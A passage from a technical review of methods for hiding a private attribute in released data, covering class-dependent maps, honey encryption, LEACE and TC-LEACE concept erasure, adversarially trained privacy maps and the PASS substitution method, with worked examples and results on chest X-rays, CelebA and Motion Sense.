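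Knowing someone's height or approximate weight is different, because it is knowledge about X. Call this knowledge T. To protect the class from someone who has it, messages must have the same distribution in every class among people with the same T:

p(z|c,s,t) = f(z,s,t) for every class c

A map can satisfy the original condition but not this one, in which case I(Z;C|S) is zero but I(Z;C|S,T) is not. The maps in the weight experiment don't fully satisfy even the original condition, because they only approximately hide the class.

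In the earlier two-class example, with means of 60 and 90 kg, the map hides the class perfectly from a stranger, who can't tell whether a message of 2 means 80 or 110 kg. Now suppose that an eavesdropper can judge the patient's weight by eye, with a Gaussian error that has a standard deviation of 5 kg. If the patient looks about 80 kg, a message of 2 almost certainly means 80 kg.

| What the eavesdropper has | Correct guesses of the class |
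|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Transformed message only | 50% |
| Estimate by eye only | 91.0% |
| Original reading, with or without the estimate | 93.3% |
| Transformed message and the estimate | 99.9% |

The perfectly private map is worse than no map against this eavesdropper, who can roughly estimate a patient's weight by sight. Someone who has the original reading and knows that a patient weighs exactly 80 kg learns nothing more by looking at them, and is still unsure of the class because both classes include people of that weight. The transformed message leaves two possible weights that are always 30 kg apart, so a rough estimate removes nearly all doubt about the class.

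### The weight category as a key

In effect, the doctor and the patient use the weight category as a very weak secret key. Four categories provide at most 2 bits, and an eavesdropper who guesses "healthy weight" has the right key for 64% of the test set. NIST, the US standards agency, requires federal systems to provide at least 112 bits of security until the end of 2030 and 128 bits after that, which is too many possibilities for anyone to try. An eavesdropper can try all four categories instantly, so the scheme depends entirely on the wrong decodings looking believable.

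Cryptographers have studied this kind of protection for messages encrypted with weak passwords. Juels and Ristenpart's *Honey Encryption* converts each message into a number, giving likely messages a larger share of the possible numbers, and encrypts that number with the password. Decrypting with a wrong password produces a random number, which converts back into a believable message. An attacker who tries every password gets a list of candidate messages and, ideally, cannot tell which one is real.

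Even the passwords Juels and Ristenpart worry about are much stronger keys than a weight category. They cite a study of more than 69 million users in which 1.08% used the most common password. They also warn that honey encryption loses its extra protection if the attacker has side information about the message.

Oprisanu, Dessimoz and De Cristofaro (2019), in *How Much Does GenoGuard Really "Guard"?*, tested this weakness in a tool that applies honey encryption to genetic data. When the password was easy to guess, an attacker who already knew 2.5% of a person's sequence could rule out most of the decoys and recover the rest of the sequence. A strong password prevented this, but the encrypted data still improved the attacker's guesses about the unknown parts by up to 15% over the best methods that did not use that data. In the weight example, a person's height plays a similar role to the known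 part of the sequence.

Juels and Ristenpart also assume that the key and the message are independent. Otherwise, an attacker may be able to test each decoded message against the key that produced it. Here the key is a category of the message, so anyone who knows the patient's age and sex can run this test. CDC's *Plotting and Interpreting BMI-for-Age* describes a nine-year-old boy with a BMI of 15.2, which is at the 28th percentile and therefore healthy. The same BMI would be underweight in an 18-year-old. If the healthy-weight map decodes an 18-year-old's message to a BMI of 15.2, the eavesdropper can rule out healthy weight as the category.

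An eavesdropper who learns a single true reading can usually find the key by applying the four public maps to that reading and seeing which one produces the message sent that day. They can then decode every other message the patient sends while in the same category. Ordinary honey encryption has a related limit. *Honey Encryption Beyond Message Recovery Security* proves that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always recover messages after obtaining a limited number of encryptions of known messages.

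The eavesdropper can often learn a person's weight category without a reading, just by looking. Someone who has seen the patient may already know the category, and anyone who knows it can convert each intercepted message into an exact weight. Aranki and Bajcsy's objective does not count this as a leak, since it measures only what messages reveal about C.

### What the map adds to encryption

Aranki and Bajcsy present their map as a complement to encryption, one that still hides the category if someone breaks the encryption. This could be a real benefit for overweight and obese patients when the attacker is a stranger, although the attacker might undo much of it by checking the decimals.

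Their other argument, that researchers have drawn inferences from encrypted traffic, is weaker. The attacks they cite, on internet calls and visits to medical websites, rely on the sizes and patterns of encrypted packets. A class-dependent map would not have stopped them, because changing the numbers inside a message does not hide those patterns.

The extra layer can also do harm. Juels and Ristenpart can recommend honey encryption without this concern because, if its assumptions fail, the message is still as safe as under ordinary password-based encryption. But with a class-dependent map, once the outer encryption is gone, an eavesdropper who can judge weight by eye may identify the class more easily than if the map had not been used.

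Designers have reason to plan for broken encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public but urge a faster move to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses. Moving to those standards would protect a clinic's data better than a class-dependent map would, because strong encryption protects the whole reading, even from people who know the patient's height.

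## One affine map for every record

A recipient who does not know the class cannot reverse a class-dependent map, so the released data must be useful without being reversed. The simplest option is to apply the same affine map, z = Ax + b, to every record. The data holder then needs to know the class only for the sample used to choose A and b, not for new records.

### Why the map has to lose information

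Suppose that A is invertible. Anyone who knows the map can then recover the original data:

x = A⁻¹(z − b)

The map computes Z from X, so the data-processing inequality gives I(Z;C) ≤ I(X;C). But an adversary can also compute X from Z, so the same inequality gives I(X;C) ≤ I(Z;C). Together they give

I(Z;C) = I(X;C)

Rescaling, rotating or mixing the measurements therefore hides nothing. If you multiply 100 measurements by an invertible matrix, the results leak exactly as much as the originals, even if they look meaningless. The same proof applies to invertible maps that are not affine.

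Class-dependent maps avoid this problem because each class has its own inverse. With a single map, even keeping A secret does not help much, because an adversary who knows the class of some people in the release can train a classifier directly on their released data.

The designer therefore has to destroy some information, either by adding noise or by choosing a matrix that is not invertible.

### Adding noise

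Suppose that two equally common classes have readings with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1. The best guess goes by the sign of the reading and is right Φ(1) = 84% of the time, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s leaves the means where they are but widens each class, so the accuracy becomes

Φ(1 / √(1 + s²))

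| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy of the best guess | Share of the variance of X that a linear prediction from Z recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 100% |
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 60% | 11% |
| 7.9 | 55% | 3% |

Cutting the adversary's accuracy to 55% takes noise with a standard deviation of about 7.9, almost eight times the natural spread within each class. The leak falls from 0.49 to 0.011 bits, but the noisy reading retains very little of the original. Once the noise is large, halving the adversary's advantage over a coin toss requires doubling the noise.

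In 2019, Xiao and Khisti fitted noisy affine maps, using Sibson information of order 20 to measure leakage. Their map added Gaussian noise of the same size to every record, but it also shifted each class towards the other, so it still depended partly on the class. They tested it on two equally common artificial classes with means of −3 and +3 and a variance of 1. An adversary could identify the class from the original data 99.9% of the time. The map reduced a neural-network adversary's accuracy to 74%, with an average squared change of 5.38.

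The shift accounted for most of the drop in the adversary's accuracy. If the map had used the whole 5.38 on noise, the best guess would still have been right 88% of the time. Noise alone would need an average squared change of about 570 to lower that to 55%. Moving both class means to zero would hide the class perfectly with an average squared change of only 9, but the data holder would have to know everyone's class. Xiao and Khisti also found that choosing the shift and the noise together is not a convex problem.

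When each person has several measurements, adding the same noise to all of them can hide the class with less noise than adding separate noise to each. Suppose there are ten measurements, independent within each class, each with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1 in one class and +1 in the other. An adversary who averages them guesses the class correctly 99.9% of the time. Reducing this to 55% with independent noise takes a standard deviation of about 25 on each measurement. Adding one random number per person, with a standard deviation of about 8, to all ten measurements also reduces the accuracy to 55%, and it leaves the differences between that person's measurements unchanged.

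As the shared noise grows, only those differences remain usable, so the designer might as well delete the average and release the differences alone. In this example, they contain no information about the class. Deleting the average is a projection, an affine map whose matrix removes one direction from the data. A projection doesn't help with a single measurement, because removing the only direction leaves a constant.

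### Finding the direction to remove

In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out which projection to use when the adversary is limited to linear predictors. They aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of C from Z has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. They prove that a release has this property exactly when the mean of Z is the same for every class.

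If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at that class's mean. With equal means, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so its average loss over all classes is at least that of a constant guess. If the means differ, adding a small linear term along the difference to the best constant guess lowers the log-loss.

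Equal means are also the same thing as zero covariance between Z and C. For an affine map, Cov(Z,C) = A · Cov(X,C), so the matrix must satisfy

A · Cov(X,C) = 0

With two classes, Cov(X,C) is a multiple of g, the difference between the class means. Any matrix that sends g to zero achieves linear guardedness, including one that sends everything to zero. LEACE chooses the one that changes the data least, in four steps:

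1. Centre the data by subtracting the overall mean μ.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the records together. The measurements are now uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
3. Project, by deleting the component along the whitened difference between the class means.
4. Unwhiten by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and add μ back.

For two classes, the four steps reduce to one formula:

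z = x − g · [gᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g]

The first square bracket contains the record's score under the least-squares linear rule for telling the classes apart. LEACE moves each record along g until its score is zero.

The whitening step makes the change as small as possible. After whitening, each original measurement is a weighted sum of uncorrelated parts, and with two classes the designer can arrange for only one part to be correlated with C. LEACE must remove that part, but it leaves the others unchanged because altering them would add to the squared error without reducing the correlation. This holds for each measurement separately, so LEACE minimises the average squared change however the designer weights the measurements.

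An example from the *LEACE* paper shows the benefit of whitening. The first measurement, X₁, and the private class, C, are independent, and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The second measurement is their sum, X₂ = X₁ + C. The class means differ only in X₂, so the obvious projection sets X₂ to zero, which gives an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁ instead. This hides the class equally well, but the average squared change is only 1 because X₁ is a reasonable estimate of what X₂ would be without the class.

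LEACE removes at most one dimension for a binary class, and at most k − 1 for k classes. This is a very small part of a modern embedding, the list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text or an image. To erase 18 parts of speech from the embeddings of BERT, a language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the dimensions it uses, had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech.

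They also erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, could then predict gender no better than chance, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Subtracting twice as much as LEACE does would undo the protection completely. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a map to swap one concept for its opposite inside a generative model. The map reverses the covariance between the data and the class instead of removing it. Applying it twice restores the original data, so it is invertible and hides nothing. It would still seem to protect the class if tested only with a classifier trained on the original data, because that classifier's guesses would now be systematically wrong. In the example with means of −1 and +1, the old classifier would be right only 16% of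 the time, but a retrained attacker would be right 84% of the time, as before.

### What equal means leave behind

If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, LEACE gives perfect privacy, because equalising the means makes the two distributions identical.

Other distributions can leak a lot. Suppose readings in the first class follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and those in the second follow N(0, 9). The means are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing. But readings far from zero are more likely to come from the second class. If the classes are equally common, the best rule is to guess the second class whenever the reading is more than 1.57 from zero. This rule is right for 88% of the first class and 60% of the second, or 74% overall.

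Linear guardedness does not even stop every rule based on a linear score. In the earlier example of two mirror-image classes, three-quarters of one class's values are negative and three-quarters of the other's are positive. Both classes have a mean of zero, so no linear predictor can improve on a constant guess in log-loss. Yet an adversary who guesses the class from the sign is right 75% of the time. This is possible because the guarantee covers average convex losses, which do not include the number of correct guesses.

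Kernel-based erasure applies the same idea to selected nonlinear features, but *LEACE* notes that protection fitted with one set of features has not transferred well to others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear adversary without ruining the data, unless the designer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the data could contain the class in encrypted form, which a designer could not selectively remove without being able to find it.

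### Hiding the class overall or among similar records

Linear guardedness is defined over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is often the wrong target when the recipient is supposed to learn a useful label, Y. In its main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The private class is whether the image shows a chest tube, which would reveal that the patient has had invasive treatment.

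Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so knowing the diagnosis makes it easier to guess whether a patient has a tube. This is the task's fundamental leakage. He and colleagues distinguish it from task-conditional leakage, which here is the leakage among patients with the same diagnosis.

They prove that a designer cannot remove both kinds of linear signal from a useful release when the label and the class are associated. Let π₁ be the share of class 1 with a positive label, and π₀ the share of class 0. Take any linear score computed from Z, and write g₁ and g₀ for its averages among records with positive and negative labels. Suppose there is no task-conditional leakage in the averages, so that these two numbers are the same in both classes. The average score is then

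g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀) in class 1, and g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀) in class 0

and the difference between the classes is

(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If the label and the class are associated, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average whether or not the patient has the condition, which makes it useless to a linear recipient.

In the hospital's data, 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. A score that averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others would average 0.88 for images with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. A map that achieves linear guardedness has to cancel that gap of 0.77. If it lowers the scores of everyone with a tube, it makes treated patients look healthier than untreated patients with the same diagnosis. The correction itself then makes the tube detectable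 among patients who share a diagnosis.

A stronger map would not avoid the conflict. He et al. prove a matching result for perfect privacy. If Z is independent of C but still carries information about a label Y associated with C, then Z must reveal something about C to anyone who knows Y.

A release can hide the class overall but reveal it among records with the same label, even when the label and the class are unrelated. Suppose that Y and C are independent fair bits, and that the release Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either class, so I(Z;C) = 0. But anyone who knows both Z and Y can work out C exactly, so the task-conditional leakage, I(Z;C|Y), is 1 bit.

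### The task-conditional version of LEACE

He and colleagues propose a variant called TC-LEACE. It calculates the difference between the class means separately for records with positive and negative labels, then deletes both directions using the same four steps as LEACE. The data holder needs records with known labels and classes to fit the map, but needs neither to apply it.

After this, the classes have equal means within each label group, but only on the data used to fit the map. Their overall means still differ by exactly as much as the association between the label and the class implies. TC-LEACE keeps this difference by design, because removing it damages the useful signal. Among affine maps that equalise the means within each label group, TC-LEACE changes the data least, a property it inherits from LEACE.

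Whether this is the right target depends on what the recipient is allowed to know. A hospital that has agreed to reveal the diagnosis gains little by hiding what the diagnosis implies about tubes. If the hospital must also prevent the recipient from inferring the tube from the diagnosis, TC-LEACE is unsuitable, and the hospital will have to release less information about the diagnosis.

### Two audits that miss the leak

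He and colleagues criticise two common ways of checking an erased dataset. The first is to train a linear classifier to predict the private class and confirm that it does no better than chance. If the auditor trains and tests the classifier on the same data used to fit LEACE, the dataset always passes, however much it reveals to other classifiers or about other people. LEACE makes the class means in that sample exactly equal, so the best-fitting logistic regression gives everyone the same score. Ties count as half, so its AUC, the measure used earlier for the brain scans, is exactly 0.5.

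On new records, the means are only approximately equal, because LEACE removes the direction it estimated from the sample, which differs slightly from the true one. The error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks as the sample gets larger. It is largest when one class is rare.

The second audit compares an attack on the released data with what an adversary could infer from the useful label alone. An adversary who knows only the label can reach an AUC of

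1/2 + |π₁ − π₀| / 2

which is 0.886 for the chest X-rays. If an attack on the embeddings scores less than this, the auditor concludes that they reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

An attack that beats the label-only figure proves that there is task-conditional leakage, but one that falls short does not show whether there is any. The AUC compares images with a tube to images without one, and in this dataset only about 20% of those pairs share a diagnosis. Erasure can worsen the attacker's ranking of the other 80% and lower the overall AUC, even if the attacker can still tell who has a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

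### Results on chest X-rays

The X-ray dataset contains 19,237 images from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. A pneumothorax appears in 3,196 of them and a chest tube in 1,423, and 1,253 images show both. He and colleagues turned each image into 768 numbers with RAD-DINO, a neural network trained on chest X-rays. They fitted the maps on one group of patients, trained the attackers on the released data from a second group, and tested everything on a third.

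Each attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. One version used only the embedding as input. The other also used the diagnosis, and the researchers scored it only on pairs of images that shared a diagnosis. All the figures below are AUCs.

| Measure | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tubes from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
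| Finding tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a pneumothorax, linear recipient | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a pneumothorax, neural-network recipient | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The data passed both audits after LEACE. The linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the attack on the embedding alone reached 0.804, well below 0.886. But an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still identify patients with tubes at an AUC of 0.771. Shuffling the tube labels in the attacker's training data, which removes any real signal, gave AUCs up to about 0.58.

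Among patients with the same diagnosis, TC-LEACE and LEACE leak almost equally. TC-LEACE seems to leak more in the first row, at 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE, because it keeps the association that the diagnosis itself implies. An auditor who looked only at that row would also choose the wrong map.

LEACE and TC-LEACE differ much more in usefulness. LEACE lowered the linear recipient's AUC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE by 0.042. As expected from the proof, treated patients were the most affected. On the original embeddings, the linear recipient distinguished treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUC of 0.95. This fell to 0.61 after LEACE and 0.89 after TC-LEACE. For untreated pneumothoraces, the AUC after LEACE was 0.81.

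A recipient with a neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE, so most of the diagnostic information was still in the data in nonlinear form. Most of the information about tubes also remained in that form. LEACE therefore mainly hurt recipients with simple tools, while attackers with better tools kept much of their advantage.

Part of the remaining leak came from fitting the map on different patients. When He and colleagues fitted the maps on the same embeddings they released, TC-LEACE reduced the linear attacker's score to 0.50 and 0.48 in the two diagnosis groups, which is chance. LEACE left it at 0.56 and 0.53, as expected from the conflict between the two targets. A neural-network attacker given the diagnosis still scored 0.74 after LEACE and 0.66 after TC-LEACE.

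They also tested a method that earlier researchers had proposed for protecting X-ray embeddings. It subtracts from each patient's embedding whatever a linear regression on that patient's own class predicts. Apart from a constant shift, this matches a version of LEACE in the original paper for data holders who know everyone's class, and it equalises the overall means with an even smaller change to the data. The method made the leak worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the neural-network attacker's AUC rose from 0.877 on the original embeddings to 0.944, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with embeddings from another medical network, BiomedCLIP.

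The method is class-dependent, and it overcorrects. The average image with a tube differs from the average image without one partly because most patients with tubes have a pneumothorax. If a patient has both a tube and a pneumothorax, subtracting the whole difference from their image moves it away from the images of others with the same diagnosis, and a classifier can learn to detect this shift.

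These results come from a single pair of attributes, and few images showed a tube but no pneumothorax. Each test group had only about 34 such images, and TC-LEACE had about 100 from which to estimate the direction to remove for images without pneumothorax. On images without pneumothorax, the linear attacker did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.65) than after LEACE (0.61). A hospital using the method would need enough patients in all four combinations of label and class.

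### Results on 85 pairs of face attributes

To test how the strength of the association matters, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They formed 85 pairs, with one attribute as the useful label and another as the private class, and repeated the tests with embeddings from four general-purpose networks. The attributes are not really private, but they allow many more comparisons than one hospital's data. The size of the gap π₁ − π₀ ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

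After LEACE, the average results depended almost entirely on who was attacking:

| Attacker after LEACE | Average AUC across the four networks |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |
| Best attacker, among people with the same useful label | 0.860 to 0.900 |

LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original leak, measured as the attacker's advantage over chance among people with the same label. TC-LEACE lowered the attacker's AUC by only a further 0.004 to 0.009.

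The two maps differed clearly in usefulness only where the label and the private class were strongly associated. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the part of a linear recipient's loss that comes from comparing people in different private classes. In the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it deletes two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the average improvement was small and not statistically significant after correction for the number of planned tests.

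A designer can estimate this cost before erasing anything. Suppose that a linear recipient can detect the label with an AUC of a within each private class, that the scores are Gaussian with equal variances, and that the label and the class are positively associated. After LEACE, the AUC for comparing people who have both the label and the class with people who have neither is about

Φ((1 − β) · Φ⁻¹(a)), where β = π₁ − π₀

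If a is 0.9, a weak association of β = 0.1 lowers this to 0.88, but β = 0.77, as in the X-rays, lowers it to 0.62. In the CelebA tests, a more general version of the formula accounted for 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in this part of the loss. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, but the actual loss was 0.128 because LEACE only approximately equalised the means for new patients.

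Neither map gives much protection against someone who can train a small neural network on labelled examples. He and colleagues advise data holders worried about such attackers either to restrict who can obtain the data or to use a nonlinear method that targets the leak within each label group. They do not provide such a method.

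## Nonlinear maps trained against an adversary

If a small neural network can recover the class after LEACE has equalised the means, a designer can train the release map against such a network. The map can also be a neural network, which can change the data in ways that no projection can. This works well in simple cases, but a map that hides the class from the network it was trained against may still leak a lot to a new classifier. Several later methods therefore train the map without an adversary. All the methods in this section try to reduce I(Z;C), the leak over the whole population, and none directly targets the leak among records that share a useful label.

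### Training two networks against each other

Tripathy, Wang and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks*, train a release map with parameters θ alongside a classifier with parameters φ. For each release z, the classifier states a probability Q(c|z) for every class. The two networks share one loss:

min over θ, max over φ of E[log₂ Q(C|Z)] + λ E[d(X,Z)]

The first term is the average log-probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The classifier's updates raise it and the map's updates lower it. The second term is the distortion, weighted by λ. Without this term, the map could release the same value for everyone. If the recipient wants a label Y, the designer can replace the distortion with the loss of a second classifier that predicts Y from Z.

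Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of records with known classes and pass them through the map.
2. Adjust the classifier so that it gives the true classes higher probabilities.
3. Adjust the map so that the classifier gives the true classes lower probabilities, while keeping the distortion small.
4. Draw a new batch and start again.

Tripathy and colleagues use random maps because a deterministic map generally cannot reach the best trade-off between leakage and distortion. Randomness complicates step 3, where the software must compute how a small change in θ would alter each release. Drawing the noise first solves this problem. For example, the map can draw a standard Gaussian vector u and release z = μ(x) + A(x)u, where a neural network computes μ and A from the record x. With u fixed, z changes smoothly with θ.

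They tested the method on artificial data for which they could calculate the best possible trade-off. In one case, a private and a useful quantity were both Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.85, and the map saw only the useful one. If the mean squared error may be at most D, the smallest possible leak is

½ log₂ [1 / (1 − 0.85² (1 − D))]

which is 0.92 bits for D = 0 and 0.32 bits for D = 0.5. The trained networks came very close to the optimum without being told the distribution, both here and in a case where the variables had ten possible values. Huang and colleagues had independently developed a similar method, generative adversarial privacy, which they first tested on binary private variables.

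### Why a defeated classifier proves little

A classifier's log-loss gives an estimate of the leak, namely H(C) minus the classifier's average loss. The estimate is exact only if the classifier states the true probabilities, p(c|z). Otherwise its loss rises by the average divergence between the true probabilities and the stated ones, so

estimated leak = I(Z;C) − E[D(p(c|Z) ‖ Q(c|Z))]

The estimate is therefore a lower bound on the leak, and it equals the leak only if the classifier is the best possible one for the current map. In practice, the classifier is a network of limited size that has had a few updates since the map last changed.

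A lower bound is still informative when the map is fixed, because a high value proves that there is a leak. It is much less reliable as a training target, because the map can lower the estimate either by removing information about C or by widening the gap between the bound and the true value, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

Suppose C is a fair binary class and the map releases it unchanged. The classifier has learned to give the matching class a probability of 0.9, so the estimated leak is 0.85 bits. If the map now releases the opposite value, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.1. Its loss rises to 3.32 bits and the estimated leak falls to −2.32 bits, although the true leak is 1 bit in both cases.

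Some methods train the map to make the classifier uncertain instead of wrong, so that training doesn't reward the map for swapping how it encodes the private classes. But a better classifier might still predict the private class easily from the transformed data.

### Six methods and a new attacker

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) gave an early warning that classifiers trained afterwards could still recover attributes that adversarial training had seemed to remove. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in six adversarially trained methods, using Motion Sense, a set of accelerometer and gyroscope recordings from 24 people. The private classes were gender and identity, and the useful label was the person's activity.

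Their attacker has the training data and can pass any record through the finished map. It trains a new neural network of moderate size on the releases and their true classes, and does not need to know how the map works inside. Anyone who makes a map public should expect to face this kind of retrained attacker.

Chen and colleagues report the normalised accuracy gain:

(accuracy on released data − baseline accuracy) / (accuracy on original data − baseline accuracy)

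with negative values set to zero. A gain of 0% means that the classifier does no better than naming the most common class, and 100% means that the map has hidden nothing from it.

| Method | Gender, classifier used in training | Gender, new attacker | Identity, classifier used in training | Identity, new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR | 14.2% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| GAP | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
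| MSDA | 0.0% | 65.4% | 5.9% | 46.6% |
| BDQ | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |
| PPDAR | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
| MaSS | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |

With Huang and colleagues' generative adversarial privacy (GAP), the classifier used in training ended up identifying gender correctly 57.0% of the time, exactly the baseline. The new attacker was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% on the original data. It also identified the right person out of 24 in 48.1% of cases. The new attacker gained slightly less against ALR and BDQ, the two methods whose only objective is uncertainty, but their results varied a lot between runs.

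A designer could use a larger classifier or update it more times between changes to the map. Either change would probably narrow the gap, but the designer would still not know how large the remaining gap is.

### Replacing each record with someone else's

Chen and colleagues' own method, also called PASS, needs no classifier for the private class. It draws a fixed set of real records from the training data, 4,096 in most of their experiments, and releases one of these in place of each new record. A neural network turns the new record x into a list of numbers f(x), and each possible substitute z has a learned list g(z). The probability of releasing z is

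p(z|x) = exp[cos(f(x), g(z)) / 0.01] / Σ exp[cos(f(x), g(z′)) / 0.01]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and the sum runs over all the substitutes z′. Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences in similarity, so the map strongly prefers the closest substitutes.

The objective is to minimise

I(Z;C) − λ I(Z;Y) − μ I(Z;X)

The weights λ and μ reward keeping the useful label and keeping the record's other features. PASS handles the private term with an upper bound. Because there are only N possible releases, H(Z) cannot exceed log₂ N, so

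I(Z;C) = H(Z) − H(Z|C) ≤ log₂ N − H(Z|C)

The map can lower this bound by spreading the records of each class more evenly over the substitutes. With 4,096 substitutes, log₂ N is 12 bits. If the releases from each class have an entropy of 11.9 bits, the leak is at most 0.1 bits, whatever classifier an attacker uses. But the bound can be very loose. A map that always released the same record would leak nothing, but its bound would be 12 bits.

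The full training loss, for one private class and one label with k possible values, is

−H(Z|C) + λ log k · E[−log p(Y′ = Y | X)] + μ H(Z|X)

where Y′ is the substitute's own label. The second term favours substitutes with the same label as the original. The third makes each record use only a few substitutes, which pulls against the first. The two are compatible if each substitute stands in for a small group of similar records from different classes. In a set of voice recordings, one clip might replace a few men and a few women who all said "seven".

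The main text of the PASS paper wrongly puts minus signs before the last two terms, while the derivation in the appendix has the correct plus signs. The derivation also requires μ to be at most the number of private attributes, but the theorem as printed uses the number of useful attributes.

Chen and colleagues prove that the expected loss plus a known constant is an upper bound on the objective. The proof covers training in small batches. The entropy of Z within a class is on average lower in a batch than in the full data, so estimating the leak from a batch gives too high a value.

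This theorem limits the weighted total, so a map that leaks can still score well if it is very useful. A designer who wants a limit on the leak alone has to calculate log₂ N − H(Z|C) separately, on records not used in training. Chen and colleagues report attackers' accuracy instead.

They also link the method to local differential privacy. If no release moves the attacker's beliefs by more than γ nats of divergence, the probabilities that an ideal attacker assigns to the private classes, averaged over the map's randomness, differ by at most √(2γ) between any two records. For γ = 0.01, the bound is 0.14. Training does not enforce the limit on every release, so the designer would have to check that it holds.

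### How well substitution worked

On Motion Sense, the new attacker predicted neither gender nor identity better than the baseline, while an activity classifier kept 98.1% of its normalised gain. The attacker still gained nothing when Chen and colleagues trained PASS on half the data and gave the attacker all of it.

Because every release is a real recording, a recipient can often keep using existing software. An activity classifier trained only on original data kept 97.6% of its gain on PASS's releases, but only between 0% and 10.2% on the output of five of the six older methods.

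The result for speech is less conclusive. In recordings of spoken digits, PASS reduced the gain for gender to zero and kept 96.5% of the gain for the digit. But 80% of the recordings came from one gender, so the attacker could have assigned a much higher probability to the other gender for some recordings and still guessed the majority gender every time. As in Aranki and Bajcsy's weight test, accuracy for each class would have been more informative.

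PASS hides a private class less well when a useful label is closely tied to it. It hid gender well in celebrity photographs, where the attacker was right 61.3% of the time against a baseline of 59.4%. But when Chen and colleagues used PASS to hide five attributes, including smiling, and keep only "high cheekbones", the attacker still recognised smiles 83.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% on the original photographs and a baseline of 50.8%. Smiling and high cheekbones were also the most strongly associated pair in He and colleagues' tests.

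Another theorem in the paper extends the earlier limit of H(Y|C) bits to maps that leak:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;C) + H(Y|C)

Once the release carries H(Y|C) bits about the label, every further bit about the label requires at least one bit of leakage. PASS's weights determine how much leakage is accepted, so a designer with a strict privacy limit has to adjust them until the map meets that limit.

The substitutes that PASS publishes are real recordings or photographs from the training set, so the people in them need to have agreed to publication.

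### Measuring dependence with kernels

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) also train without an adversarial classifier. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence calculated directly from a sample.

The measure extends covariance. LEACE makes the covariance between Z and C zero, but nonlinear functions of Z may still vary with C. Two variables are independent exactly when every function f(Z) has zero covariance with every function g(C). Checking every function is impossible, but a kernel makes it possible to check a very large family at once. A kernel k(z,z′) scores the similarity of two records. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical records and falls towards zero as they move apart.

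The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, adds up the squared covariances over a complete set of matched pairs of functions. For n records, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

where K holds the similarities between all pairs of releases, L holds the similarities between their classes, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. With two equally common classes, and a class similarity of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, this reduces to

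HSIC = (W − B) / 4

Here W is the average similarity of two releases from the same class, and B is the average similarity of two releases from different classes.

HSIC detects the difference between the earlier N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) classes, which LEACE misses. With σ = 1, W is 0.403 and B is 0.302, so HSIC is 0.025.

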